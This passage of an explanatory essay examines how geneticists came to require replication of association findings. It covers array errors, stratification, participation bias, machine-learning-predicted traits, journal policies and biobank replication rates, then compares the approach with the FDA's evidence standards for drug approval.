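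One clue was that the strongest SNPs stood alone in the paper's own plot of p-values, as *Serious flaws revealed in longevity genes study* (2010) pointed out. A real association usually shows up in neighbouring SNPs too, because of linkage disequilibrium, but an array can misread one SNP and read its neighbours correctly. Kari Stefansson, the founder of the Icelandic company deCODE Genetics, also predicted that the team had used the suspect array for about 10% of the centenarians. The paper had not given the number, but when asked, Sebastiani said it was 108 of 1,055, according to CARP's *Scientists Criticize Study on Genetics of Old Age* (2010).

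The team's precautions were mostly against problems with the controls. It compared its control groups with one another and repeated the analysis with 867 controls from a study of Parkinson's disease, but neither check could expose a fault in the centenarians' data. The team also did not report in the paper which array it had used for each participant, so readers could not tell whether the discovery and replication samples shared the fault.

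Sebastiani at first thought the problem affected only the top two SNPs, while Stefansson thought it affected all 33. The team corrected the data and resubmitted the paper, but according to Alzforum's *Research Brief*, the editors found that the new data did not meet the journal's standards for GWAS. In July 2011 the team retracted the paper, blaming errors in the array and inadequate quality control. It maintained that the main findings still held, although the details had changed so much that they amounted to a new report.

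In 2007, *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* had already recommended a remedy, which was to measure the most important SNPs again with a second technology and check that neighbouring SNPs in strong linkage disequilibrium give similar results. Checking 33 SNPs this way would have taken little work compared with the original study. Using the same array for cases and controls is also standard practice, as the geneticist David Goldstein told Medical Xpress.

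### Ancestry and the height of Europeans

Population stratification is harder to detect because it can occur even when every measurement is correct. In the best-known recent case, several teams reported from 2012 onward that natural selection partly explained why northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans.

Their evidence came mostly from GIANT, a consortium that combined 79 GWAS of height covering 253,288 people. The teams used GIANT's results to calculate polygenic scores, which add up many variants, each weighted by its estimated effect on the trait. Average height scores rose from south to north more steeply than random changes in variant frequency could explain. Most of the papers reported p-values below 10⁻⁵, and some teams replicated the result in other datasets.

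Two teams then repeated the analysis with UK Biobank. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, used four GWAS of height, two of which they had run themselves, and none showed a gradient from south to north. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, tested whether European populations differed in their scores by more than chance would explain. Using variants with p-values below 0.01, they got a p-value of 10⁻²²⁰ with GIANT's effect estimates and 5 × 10⁻⁷ with UK Biobank's. When they estimated the effects by comparing siblings in UK Biobank, the signal disappeared.

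Something other than genes, such as diet, may also make northerners taller. Any variant that is more common in the north will then seem to add a little height. Researchers adjust for ancestry to prevent this, but each of GIANT's 79 studies did so separately, and a small study cannot measure patterns of ancestry precisely.

The bias in each variant's estimated effect was tiny. For 1,652 leading variants, the estimates from GIANT and UK Biobank were closely correlated (r² = 0.78), so an ordinary replication would have revealed little wrong. But where the two differed, GIANT tended to estimate larger positive effects for versions that were more common in Britain than in Tuscany. This pattern accounted for only 6% of the variation in the differences, but it pointed the same way across so many variants that it accumulated when their effects were added into a score, while the noise largely cancelled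 out. The error was in a conclusion that depended on small biases in thousands of estimates, and Sohail and colleagues did not question GIANT's genome-wide significant associations.

Family-based designs are the standard remedy. A child inherits one of each parent's two versions at random, and full siblings have the same ancestry. If siblings who inherit one version are taller on average than their brothers and sisters who do not, ancestry cannot be the reason. The transmission disequilibrium test applies the same principle to diseases by comparing the versions that parents passed on to an affected child with the versions they did not. These designs need more measurements, and they have less statistical power because they use only differences within families.

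One of the teams that claimed selection had used this remedy. It analysed about 17,500 pairs of siblings and found the same gradient as GIANT. In November 2018, after Berg and colleagues released a first version of their paper, the researchers who produced the sibling data reported that a software bug had left their published estimates uncorrected for ancestry. The corrected estimates showed no consistent signal of selection.

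The faulty sibling data contained a warning sign. The ancestral version of each variant, the one that existed before the mutation, appeared to increase height at 1,201 of 1,642 positions (73%). In the corrected data, it did so at 851 of 1,699 (50%). A smaller sibling study of 4,819 people had also agreed with GIANT, but it had used GIANT to choose its variants. Berg and colleagues note that this can introduce a bias even if the new estimates are correct.

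UK Biobank was a better test because its sources of bias were different. Its British participants have fairly similar ancestry, and Berg and colleagues found no gradient even without adjusting for ancestry, so the homogeneous sample seems to have mattered more than the statistical correction. Sohail and colleagues also found that the link between height and north–south ancestry runs in the opposite direction within the UK, so any leftover bias would be unlikely to reproduce GIANT's bias.

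Some selection on height may still have occurred. A separate test checks whether variants that increase height have become more common over the past 2,000 years, by measuring the correlation between a variant's recent change in frequency and the strength of its association with height. Sohail and colleagues found a correlation of 0.078 with GIANT's data. A later study of siblings, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, found a much weaker correlation of 0.012, with an uncertainty range of 0.003 to 0.020, which excludes zero.

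### Who joins a biobank

UK Biobank invited about nine million people, and 5.5% of them took part. Participants are healthier and better educated than the population they came from. Selective participation can create an association between a variant and a trait if both affect whether people join.

Suppose 4,000 people divide evenly into four groups by whether they carry a genetic variant and whether they smoke, so that the two are unrelated. If 10% of people with neither characteristic join a study, 6% of people with only one, and 2% of people with both, the sample will contain 100 non-smoking non-carriers, 60 smoking non-carriers, 60 non-smoking carriers and 20 smoking carriers. Among participants, 25% of carriers smoke, compared with 37.5% of non-carriers, so the variant appears to protect against smoking. This is an exaggerated example of collider bias. Another study that attracts the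 same kinds of people will find the same association.

*Genetic analyses identify widespread sex-differential participation bias* (Pirastu, Cordioli and colleagues, 2021) tested for this bias with a negative control, an analysis that should find nothing if the data are sound. The control was a GWAS of sex that left out the X and Y chromosomes. No known mechanism makes genetic variants on the other chromosomes more common in one sex at conception, yet the GWAS found 158 genome-wide significant associations among 2.46 million customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe.

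One of these associations even replicated. The version of FTO that increases body mass index was slightly more common in men, with an odds ratio of 1.02 and a p-value of 4.4 × 10⁻³⁶. In UK Biobank, the odds ratio was also 1.02, in the same direction, and the p-value was 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, low enough to pass a replication threshold corrected for all 158 associations.

Pirastu and colleagues considered other explanations. Some array probes for other chromosomes also bind to the X or Y, which produces false differences between men and women. This problem might have affected 18 of the 78 associated variants that the arrays measured directly, but 49 of the 78 passed all of the team's quality filters. Differences in survival were also unlikely to be the cause, because the effects were similar in people aged 30 or younger.

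The strongest evidence came from comparing cohorts that recruit in different ways. In 23andMe and UK Biobank, whose participants volunteer, genetic differences seemed to explain 3.0% and 2.3% of the variation in sex. They explained no significant share in three cohorts from Finland, Japan and Denmark, which collect samples during medical care or from routine blood tests. These three cohorts together had almost 395,000 people, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the difference.

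There is some evidence against this interpretation. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites one study that found no sex-specific genetic effects on participation in UK Biobank, and another that attributed many of the biobank's apparent associations with sex to faulty probes. The second objection is weaker for the 23andMe data, because Pirastu and colleagues had already filtered out suspect probes.

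Researchers can also correct for participation bias by giving more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in a biobank. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, compared UK Biobank with a representative health survey on 14 characteristics, including education, employment and smoking. They then ran weighted GWAS of 19 traits. Weighting reduced the estimated effect by at least 20% for 420 of the 1,690 significant variants and increased it by at least 20% for 290. They found no evidence that weighting reversed the direction of any effect.

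Some of these changes are probably noise, because the weighting cut the effective sample size by almost two-thirds. For a variant near the significance threshold, a change of 20% could easily be chance. But the weighting also reduced the apparent heritability of sex from 2.1% to 1.2%, which is expected if participation bias had caused much of it. On this evidence, participation bias changes the size of associations more often than it creates them. The bias can do more damage in analyses that combine many variants. For example, the weighting reduced the estimated genetic correlation between body mass index and smoking from 0.27 to 0.13.

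The size of the correction is uncertain. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* also studied UK Biobank and found that heritability estimates rose after correction, whereas Schoeler and colleagues found that they fell for four of the five traits with a significant change. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers have measured in both the biobank and the wider population.

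The problem also affects biobanks that recruit through hospitals. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* compared participants in a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, with the health system's other patients. The two groups differed in how much care they used and in their social circumstances. Weighting for these differences increased the number of known associations that replicated, and the study suggests weighting could also help identify false associations.

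A second biobank is a good check on participation bias only if it recruits differently. *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* notes that the large American programme All of Us also relies on volunteers, so it may share some of UK Biobank's bias. The Danish cohort in Pirastu and colleagues' study used dried blood spots that hospitals had routinely collected from newborns, so nobody had to volunteer. Even two volunteer cohorts can have different biases. Genetic variants associated with more education were more common in women than in men in UK Biobank, but less common in women in 23andMe. A replication would have exposed that discrepancy but missed the one at FTO.

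Comparing relatives can reveal the bias within a single biobank. If a genetic variant makes people more likely to join, it should be more common in the stretches of DNA that two participating siblings both inherited from the same parent than in the stretches where they differ. *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes* reports such comparisons in UK Biobank, using 16,668 sibling pairs and 4,427 parent-child pairs.

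### Traits predicted by machine learning

Large biobanks often lack the measurement a researcher wants. Brain scans, bone scans and many blood tests are expensive, so UK Biobank has them for only some of its participants. Many studies now train a machine learning model on the people who have the measurement, predict it for everyone else, and run a GWAS on the predictions.

Qiongshi Lu's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison showed how this can go wrong with type 2 diabetes. The group took 408,325 UK Biobank participants with known diagnoses, hid the diagnoses of three-quarters of them, and predicted the hidden diagnoses from other data. The predictions correlated at 0.6 with the real diagnoses, similar to the accuracy in published studies.

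The group then ran a GWAS of predicted diabetes. Of the regions that reached genome-wide significance, 81% did not reach it in a GWAS of the real diagnoses. This figure overstates the problem, because a real association can be too weak to pass such a strict threshold. But 17% did not reach even a p-value of 0.05 in the GWAS of real diagnoses, and 16% did not reach it in a separate study of about 900,000 people.

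The main cause was a blood test called HbA1c, which was the model's strongest predictor. It measures how much sugar has attached to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The result depends on both blood sugar and how long red blood cells live. A variant that affects only red blood cells can therefore change a person's predicted diabetes without changing their risk of the disease. If another biobank also predicts diabetes from HbA1c, it will probably find the same false associations.

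An overall comparison of the two GWAS would not have exposed the error either. The genetic correlation between predicted and real diabetes was 0.99, because most variants had similar effects on both. As with height, two GWAS can agree closely across the genome even when particular conclusions are seriously wrong.

In 2024 the group published a correction called POP-GWAS. It requires real measurements for some participants, and predictions for those same people as well as for everyone else. For each variant,

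corrected effect = effect on the real trait + w × (effect on predictions in everyone else − effect on predictions in the measured group)

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the predictions are more accurate. If a variant affects HbA1c through red blood cells, its false association with diabetes appears in both terms inside the brackets and cancels out on average. The result is therefore unbiased even if the model is poor, although a poor model adds little information.

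In the diabetes test, POP-GWAS found 13 regions, compared with six from the real diagnoses in the measured group alone. All 13 were genome-wide significant in the GWAS of everyone's real diagnoses. If the correlation between predictions and real values is 0.6, though, even an unlimited number of predictions helps no more than measuring 56% more people would. For bone density, with scans for about 40,000 people and predictions for 368,000 more, the method increased the effective sample size by between 10% and 51%, depending on the part of the skeleton.

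The group extended the method to rare variants in November 2024, according to the version history of its software, *POP-TOOLS* (2024). *From Foundations to Frontiers*, a review of the year's best bioinformatics papers, discusses the method alongside another shortcut, often used for diseases of old age such as Alzheimer's, in which parents' diagnoses replace participants' own. A second biobank that uses the same kind of family history could repeat any errors in it, so the remedy is again to compare the substitute with real diagnoses.

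### From association to cause

An association can pass all of these checks without identifying a cause. The measured variant may only be correlated with the causal one, and a replication in people of similar ancestry will usually preserve that correlation. Even the causal variant may affect a gene other than the nearest one. More replications of the association do not settle which variant is causal or which gene it affects. Researchers need other evidence, such as experiments that change the variant in cells and measure the effect.

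The variant may also act indirectly, as FTO affects diabetes through body weight. A variant can also be associated with a trait because it influences how parents raise their children. Children who inherit it will then differ on average from other children, even if their own copy has no effect. Comparing siblings removes most of this effect as well, because siblings grow up with the same parents.

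Formal methods for inferring causes can also fail. One of them, Mendelian randomization, uses genetic variants as a natural experiment. If variants that increase body mass index are also associated with heart disease, for example, this suggests that the first causes the second. The method assumes that the variants are not linked to the outcome in some other way, and participation bias can violate that assumption. When Pirastu and colleagues applied the method to their GWAS of sex, the results in both 23andMe and UK Biobank supported a causal effect of body mass index on whether a person is male or female.

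## How replication became a condition of publication, and what it achieved

Editors asked geneticists to replicate their findings years before most geneticists did so. In 1999 *Nature Genetics* published an editorial, "Freely associating", about the many candidate-gene findings that other teams could not reproduce. *Genetics in psychiatry* (Buxbaum, Baron-Cohen and Devlin, 2010) quotes the editorial's description of an ideal study, which would have a large sample, small p-values, a large effect and an independent replication in the same paper. The association would also make biological sense, involve a variant that changes the gene's product, and appear both within families and among unrelated people.

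Some of this advice turned out to be wrong. Most common variants that affect disease have small effects, so a rule favouring large ones would have excluded nearly everything GWAS later found. Buxbaum and colleagues also downgraded biological plausibility to a bonus, because in psychiatry a researcher can build a story from the mere fact that a gene is active in the brain. But they still called replication the "sine qua non" of a meaningful conclusion, and they wanted it done in a separate sample rather than in half of a split one.

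The editorial was only advice, and it changed little at first. By 2010, researchers had published more than 100 association studies of autism and related conditions, but Buxbaum and colleagues counted fewer than ten that had replicated consistently.

Editors sometimes preferred to publish early and let others check. In December 2003, *PLoS Biology* published a paper linking the gene GAD2 to obesity. Patterson and Cardon (2005), in *Replication Publication*, explain that the editors and reviewers knew the evidence was only suggestive. The editors and reviewers supported publication because conclusive evidence was hard to get, obesity was a major health problem, and other teams could then test the idea. Another team tested it in much larger samples and found no association. The journal published that result too, 21 months after the original paper.

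### The Parkinson's disease scan of 2005

The problem persisted in an early genome-wide search for Parkinson's disease genes, even though researchers no longer had to guess which genes mattered and the search included a second sample.

In *High-resolution whole-genome association study of Parkinson disease* (2005), Maraganore and colleagues tested 198,345 SNPs in 443 pairs of siblings, one with the disease and one without. They found 1,793 SNPs with p-values below 0.01 and tested these again in 332 more patients and 332 unrelated controls. Eleven again had p-values below 0.01, with effects in the same direction. The strongest association, in the gene SEMA5A, had a combined p-value of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶.

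These results are close to what chance would produce. If none of the 1,793 SNPs had any effect, about 18 would have a p-value below 0.01 in the second sample, and about nine of those would show an association in the same direction as in the first. Testing 198,345 SNPs with no effect would also be expected to produce one or two p-values as small as the best one, which was about 150 times the threshold for genome-wide significance.

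The *American Journal of Human Genetics*, which had published the scan, printed a set of responses the following year. Two teams had retested 12 or 13 of the reported SNPs, and another had re-examined SEMA5A. *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, the Working Group's 2007 paper, describes these responses as a failure to replicate the original findings and as an example of the negative results that journals should publish.

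The scan had a built-in confirmation test, but its threshold of 0.01 was far too lenient for the 1,793 SNPs carried forward. Dividing 0.05 by 1,793 would have given a threshold of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. The sample was also too small for a strict threshold to be of much use. For a variant that makes up 24% of copies in patients and 20% in controls, 332 people in each group give only about a 21% chance of a p-value below even 0.01.

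### What the 2007 Working Group asked for

By 2006, the lack of agreed standards was holding the field back, according to *Advancing digital sensing in mental health research*, which presents the episode as a lesson for a newer field. Two institutes of the US National Institutes of Health therefore brought together researchers, journal editors and their own staff in the Working Group.

The group called replication "essential for establishing the credibility" of an association, but wrote that requiring it with every initial study "may not be necessary", as long as the authors stressed that their findings were preliminary. It thought such studies could still be valuable, especially if the authors released their complete results so that others could follow them up. People sometimes summarize this advice too strongly, as a rule that every GWAS must include a replication.

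The group treated whether to believe an association and whether to publish it as separate decisions, which later accounts tend to merge. It expected replication, possibly several rounds of it, before an association was believed. For publication, it wanted to balance speed and reliability. It saw "substantial added value" in a paper that combined a search with its replication, but did not want useful data to stay unpublished until a second sample was available.

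It also listed cases in which editors might relax the expectation. For a rare disease or a severe reaction to a drug, there may be no more patients to study. Repeating a study may be unethical if it involves a harmful exposure. And if a finding points to an effective treatment that doctors could use at once, waiting for replication could do harm.

Practice soon settled on replication anyway. In December 2008, Liu and colleagues described it as the field's common gold standard for validating an association.

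### What journals put in writing

Written policies came later, and the most demanding ones were for candidate-gene studies. In September 2011, the editor of *Behavior Genetics* announced one in Hewitt (2011), *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*. He thought it likely that many of the previous decade's findings were wrong or misleading. From then on, a paper on candidate genes would usually have to meet at least one of four conditions:

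- It is a well-powered, direct replication of an earlier result.
- It reports a new finding together with a well-powered, direct replication.
- It reports a new finding from a well-powered study that is genome-wide significant after correction for every trait, subgroup and environment tested.
- It is a meta-analysis of several studies of the same question.

A direct replication had to test the same predictors, outcome and statistical model in an independent sample. This stopped researchers from changing the hypothesis slightly each time it failed. The journal also promised to treat positive and negative replications alike. Hewitt acknowledged that there are still many ways to find and then replicate an artefact.

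The *Journal of Abnormal Child Psychology* based its policy on that of *Behavior Genetics*, which asked authors to report a replication, whatever its result. *Editorial Policy for Candidate Gene Studies* (Johnston, Lahey and Matthys, 2013) requires the first test of a candidate gene to come with a successful replication in a second sample, in the same manuscript. A team whose replication failed could therefore not meet the journal's standard for a new association. The rule keeps out false positives but hides some informative failures. Johnston and colleagues accepted that the journal would also publish fewer new findings that later turned out to be true.

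They also recommended splitting a large sample at random, so that both parts would use the same methods. Buxbaum and colleagues had rejected split samples for that very reason. Using the same methods makes a real association more likely to replicate, but it also allows a measurement error to produce the same false positive in both parts. The policy was meant to reduce false positives, so Buxbaum and colleagues have the better argument.

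*Guidelines for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Barsh, Copenhaver and colleagues, 2012) set out what *PLoS Genetics* expected of GWAS papers. Most studies that aimed to discover genes would have to reach a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, "ideally accompanied by independent replication". Experiments on a gene's function could strengthen a paper but could not make up for weak statistics. The editors described these expectations as guidance and left room for judgment.

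| Journal | Papers covered | Replication of a new finding | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Behavior Genetics*, 2011 | Candidate genes | Usually expected, whatever its result | Genome-wide significance after all corrections |
| *PLoS Genetics*, 2012 | GWAS | Ideal | Genome-wide significance, which most papers needed anyway |
| *Journal of Abnormal Child Psychology*, 2013 | Candidate genes | Required, and had to succeed | Possible waiver for a p-value below about 10⁻⁸ |

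All three journals would accept a very small p-value instead of a second sample, at least in some cases. In practice, mainly GWAS could use this option. A candidate-gene study of a few hundred people had almost no chance of reaching 5 × 10⁻⁸, so it had to include a replication. A GWAS had to meet the threshold and was strongly expected to include a replication, though reviewers and editors could waive the replication.

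That expectation has since weakened for common variants. Many of the largest GWAS of 2025 and 2026 held back no replication sample, in line with Huffman's argument that very large studies can sometimes do without one. The rules on data sharing, however, have become stricter. PLOS Genetics' current *Submission Guidelines* require authors to make all the data behind their findings available, with rare exceptions, and prohibit citing "data not shown".

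### Consortia and shared data

Funders were changing their rules at the same time. The US National Institutes of Health set up a public archive, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), for the many GWAS it supported. Anyone could see the summary results without an account, but researchers needed approval to get data on individual participants. The Working Group urged authors to post summary results online, in dbGaP or elsewhere, unless they had a strong reason not to, such as the wishes of a small community whose members had taken part.

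A candidate-gene team could test ten variants and write a paper about one. When a team posts results for every variant, anyone can check the calculations and see how the reported variant compares with the rest.

Researchers also began to pool their samples. The Working Group saw consortia as a remedy for scattered, underpowered studies and a quick way to replicate findings. It thought several independent studies could be better than one large study of the same total size, because they cover more varied populations and environments.

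*A scientometric review of genome-wide association studies* shows how fast the field then grew. The main public catalogue of GWAS has only ten entries from 2005 and 2006, but by October 2018 it covered 3,639 papers, and the largest study had more than a million participants. The review calls the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium's 2007 paper a breakthrough. It also repeats another writer's description of the paper as a masterwork of diplomacy, a reference to the many groups that had contributed data.

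Only 55% of the 89,588 associations listed in the catalogue in 2018 had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸ or less, so a listing does not mean that an association is well established. To measure how well GWAS findings replicate, researchers first have to decide which associations to count as findings.

### How well the findings have held up

Researchers have since checked thousands of GWAS findings in biobanks. Reported replication rates range from about a third to 95%, mainly because the comparisons differ in how they define replication and in their power to detect the associations.

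A 2021 comparison covered nine traits that had both an earlier GWAS and a later, independent one in UK Biobank. It used one of the strictest definitions of replication, which required a variant to be genome-wide significant in both studies, with an effect in the same direction. Of 6,289 variants that were significant in the earlier studies, 5,343 (85.0%) met this standard.

The average combines very different rates for two kinds of trait. For traits measured on a scale, such as blood pressure and body mass index, 94.8% of the variants replicated, compared with only 58.1% for diseases such as asthma and eczema. Low statistical power probably explains many of the failures. A biobank can measure blood pressure in nearly everyone, but only some participants have a given disease, and the diagnoses in their health records may be inconsistent. When the researchers replaced the genome-wide threshold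 in UK Biobank with a less strict one, 0.05 divided by the number of variants tested, the rate rose for every trait, and most for diseases.

The 6,289 variants also represent fewer than 6,289 separate discoveries. The researchers do not describe keeping only one variant from each group of correlated neighbours, so a region with a strong signal could count dozens of times. Because strong signals replicate most easily, the share of independent regions that replicated may well be lower than 85%.

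Tkachenko and colleagues kept one variant from each correlated group when they compared UK Biobank with FinnGen. To count as replicated, a variant needed the same direction of effect in the second biobank and a p-value there below 0.05 divided by the number of variants taken from the first. This threshold was about 6 × 10⁻⁶ for UK Biobank's findings and 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ for FinnGen's. By this standard, 6,577 variants replicated and 9,230 did not, a replication rate of 42%.

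This low figure depends heavily on which biobank the variants were first found in. Of the variants found in UK Biobank, 68% replicated in FinnGen, but only 34% of those found in FinnGen replicated in UK Biobank. FinnGen has fewer participants but more patients with many of the diseases, so it can detect associations that UK Biobank is likely to miss. Some variants are also much more common in Finland than elsewhere. Among the variants that failed to replicate, 23% differed greatly in frequency between the two biobanks, compared with 10% of those that replicated. Tkachenko and colleagues counted every variant that missed the threshold as a failure, including those that the second biobank had little power to detect.

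A fairer test leaves out associations that the second sample would probably miss. Lisa Bastarache, Josh Peterson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center made this easier with *The phenotype-genotype reference map* (2023), which lists 5,879 associations from 523 GWAS publications that researchers can check in any biobank with health records. They tested the map in four biobanks. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program*, which applied the same map to the American programme's data, reports that the earlier tests replicated 76% to 85% of the associations that a biobank had at least 80% power to detect.

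In All of Us itself, 1,064 of 1,421 such associations (74.9%) replicated in people of European ancestry. In other groups, 18 of 25 replicated in people of African ancestry, all 13 in Latino participants and seven of 15 in people of East Asian ancestry, but these numbers are too small to conclude much from.

If every association were real and the power calculations were right, more than 80% should have replicated. The shortfall in All of Us is modest and has several possible causes. Some of the published associations may be false, the winner's curse may have made the power look higher than it was, or health records from about 50 organizations may define diseases inconsistently. The last of these can matter a great deal. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that the replication rate plummeted when its team deliberately corrupted the biobank data.

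The team therefore proposes using the replication rate to check a biobank's quality, which only makes sense if most of the published associations are true. Nobody could have used the candidate-gene literature of 2002 this way, because so little of it replicated consistently.

One recent study suggests that an earlier confirmation may make an association more likely to replicate. *ReverseGWAS identifies combined phenotypes associated with a genotype in GWA studies* describes a method that looks for combinations of diagnoses associated with a variant. It reports 582 associations that passed tests in both a discovery and a validation sample from UK Biobank. Of the 551 that the researchers could test in FinnGen, 518 (94%) replicated.

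| Comparison | Standard for replication | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier GWAS, tested in UK Biobank | Genome-wide significant, same direction | 85% (95% for measured traits, 58% for diseases) |
| UK Biobank findings, tested in FinnGen | p below about 6 × 10⁻⁶, same direction | 68% |
| FinnGen findings, tested in UK Biobank | p below about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, same direction | 34% |
| Published findings, tested in All of Us (European ancestry) | Only associations with at least 80% power | 75% |
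| ReverseGWAS findings, tested in FinnGen | The study's own threshold, after earlier confirmation in UK Biobank | 94% |

The gap between the 94% and the 68% may have causes other than the validation sample. Associations that pass two tests in UK Biobank also tend to be stronger than those that pass one, and strong associations replicate more easily in any case. The two studies also tested different kinds of traits.

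### Which change did the work

GWAS findings hold up far better than candidate-gene findings did, but several practices that might explain this changed at around the same time. Within a few years, geneticists adopted strict significance thresholds, much larger samples, better quality control, data sharing and replication. They also began to test every variant in the same way, so they no longer chose which gene to write about.

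The table uses the Wellcome Trust consortium's formula to show how much a threshold and a replication each help to rule out chance associations. It assumes 50% power in the discovery sample and 80% power in the replication. The replication succeeds if the effect is in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05, which would happen 2.5% of the time for a variant with no effect. A success therefore multiplies the odds that the association is real by 0.80 / 0.025, or 32. The starting odds are 1 to 100,000 for a variant from a genome-wide search and 1 to 100 for a well-chosen candidate gene, which is close to the favourable end of Hirschhorn's estimate.

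| Evidence | Odds of being real, genome-wide search | Odds of being real, candidate gene |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 |
| p below 0.05, then replication | about 1 to 310 | about 3 to 1 |
| p below 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| p below 5 × 10⁻⁸, then replication | 3,200 to 1 | 3.2 million to 1 |

In a genome-wide search, the likelihood that a finding is true depends almost entirely on the significance threshold it passed. A single replication is not enough to make a finding credible if it passed only the 0.05 threshold, and it adds little if the finding is already genome-wide significant. For a candidate gene, a replication moves a finding from probably false to probably true, which may be why the strictest replication policies were for candidate-gene papers.

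The strict threshold is only useful with a large sample. To keep 50% power to detect the same variant, a study needs about 7.7 times as many people at a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ as at 0.05, so it makes little sense to credit the threshold and the sample size separately.

Several cases fit the calculation. The Parkinson's scan used a second sample but a lenient threshold, and its findings did not hold up. The researchers who linked INSIG2 to obesity confirmed the association in most of the other populations they tested, but three other teams then found no association. The Wellcome Trust consortium relied on a strict threshold and a large sample to choose its main findings, and virtually all of them have held up, as have the genome-wide significant regions from the early height study. Ramírez and colleagues held back a replication sample, but it revealed no clear error that the usual threshold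 would have missed.

These cases were not a fair sample, and the table leaves out two things that replication is supposed to guard against. One is flexible analysis. If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses of each variant and reports the best, a variant with no effect has a 64% chance of passing a threshold of 0.05, so a positive result is almost no evidence of an effect. At a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the chance rises only to one in a million. That still cuts the odds that a positive result in a genome-wide search is real from 100:1 to about 5:1, if we ignore any gain in power. A replication with a fixed plan would raise them to about 160:1.

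The other is bias, which a low p-value cannot rule out. Replication in a separate cohort can expose a bias if that cohort does not share it, but the longevity study met a strict threshold and passed a replication before outside critics found the fault in its array. Quality control would have helped more in that case than either the threshold or the replication.

Requiring replication may also have changed what researchers did before submitting a paper. In the candidate-gene era, a team could publish a weak finding and leave others to discover the error, as with GAD2. A team that has to replicate the finding itself learns of a failure first, and has less reason to pursue findings it does not expect to replicate. Findings dropped at this stage never appear in the literature, so a replication rate based on published findings cannot measure this benefit.

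A replication requirement also gives rivals a reason to cooperate, because a competitor's sample may be the only good one for testing a finding. The three diabetes teams exchanged their strongest results before publication, so each could report support from the other two. If the requirement brought such groups together, it is also partly responsible for the large samples.

However, a strict threshold creates much the same incentive. The consortium's diabetes study alone would probably have missed a typical variant at 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the teams had good reason to combine their data even without a replication rule. The written policies are also hard to credit because of when they appeared. The Working Group's paper already mentions the Wellcome Trust consortium as an example of the new, larger studies, and the three journal policies came four to six years after the surge in GWAS began. Informal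 pressure from editors and reviewers may have mattered earlier, but it is harder to document.

If a paper needs a successful replication to get into a leading journal, its authors have a reason to leave out failures, and the replications themselves become subject to selective publication. Palmer and Pe'er found that papers in *Nature Genetics* tended to report more successful replications than their statistical power would predict.

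Neighbouring fields offer an imperfect comparison. Flint and Munafò (2013), in *Candidate and non-candidate genes in behavior genetics*, report that variants affecting brain size have effects about as small as those for other traits. Yet they found many false positives in studies linking genes to brain scans, and most studies of gene-environment interactions were underpowered. Researchers in these fields had access to the same genetic knowledge as everyone else, and editors had been recommending replication since 1999. This suggests that recommending replication is not enough while samples stay small. Most of these studies were not required to replicate their findings, so the comparison cannot show what compulsory replication would have done.

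A better test would compare GWAS findings with similar p-values, sample sizes and traits, some published with a replication in the original paper and some without. If both groups replicated equally often in a new biobank, the built-in replication would have added little beyond the significance threshold. Researchers could also compare journals before and after they adopted a replication policy, using journals without one as controls, and count submissions as well as published papers to see which claims authors had stopped making. Recent GWAS without replication samples make the first comparison possible for common variants, but its results might not apply to rare variants or small studies, where chance and bias are both harder to rule out.

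## Attempts to require confirmation in other fields

Whether built-in confirmation can work in another field depends partly on whether that field shares the conditions that made it practical in genetics. Any laboratory can measure the same SNP, so a second team can test the first team's exact claim. By the mid-2000s, several groups held DNA from patients with the same disease, and retesting a few SNPs was cheap compared with searching the genome. Researchers could count their hypotheses because the genome is finite. Leading journals could turn down a paper that lacked a replication. Drug regulation, psychology and animal research each had some of these advantages.

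### Two trials for a new drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected confirmation decades before geneticists did. The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". According to the notice for the FDA's revised draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the usual interpretation was that a company needed two such trials. The trade publication Eyewire dates the expectation to the 1960s and says it was meant to keep out drugs that succeed once by luck.

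A drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, which counts only results in the drug's favour, and about a 0.06% chance (0.025²) of passing two. How much the second trial matters depends on what share of the drugs tested at this stage work. The table assumes 90% power in each trial.

| Share of tested drugs that work | False positives among drugs that pass one trial | Among drugs that pass two |
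|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 73% | 7% |

The two-trial rule had exceptions. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept a single trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and in some fields, such as cancer, single trials came to support most approvals. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017 onward, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

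In February 2026, the FDA made approval based on one pivotal trial (the kind that decides approval) its default rather than an exception. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Makary was the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. They argued that a second trial was more valuable when developers knew little about how their drugs worked, whereas today a company can often show that a drug reaches its target and changes the body's chemistry as expected. They also put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, and each one can take years.

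They added that several trials can all give misleading results if they share a flaw, such as giving the control group an outdated treatment. The FDA may still ask for more than one trial if a drug's mechanism is unclear, or if the trial has a weakness or measures only a short-term or indirect outcome.

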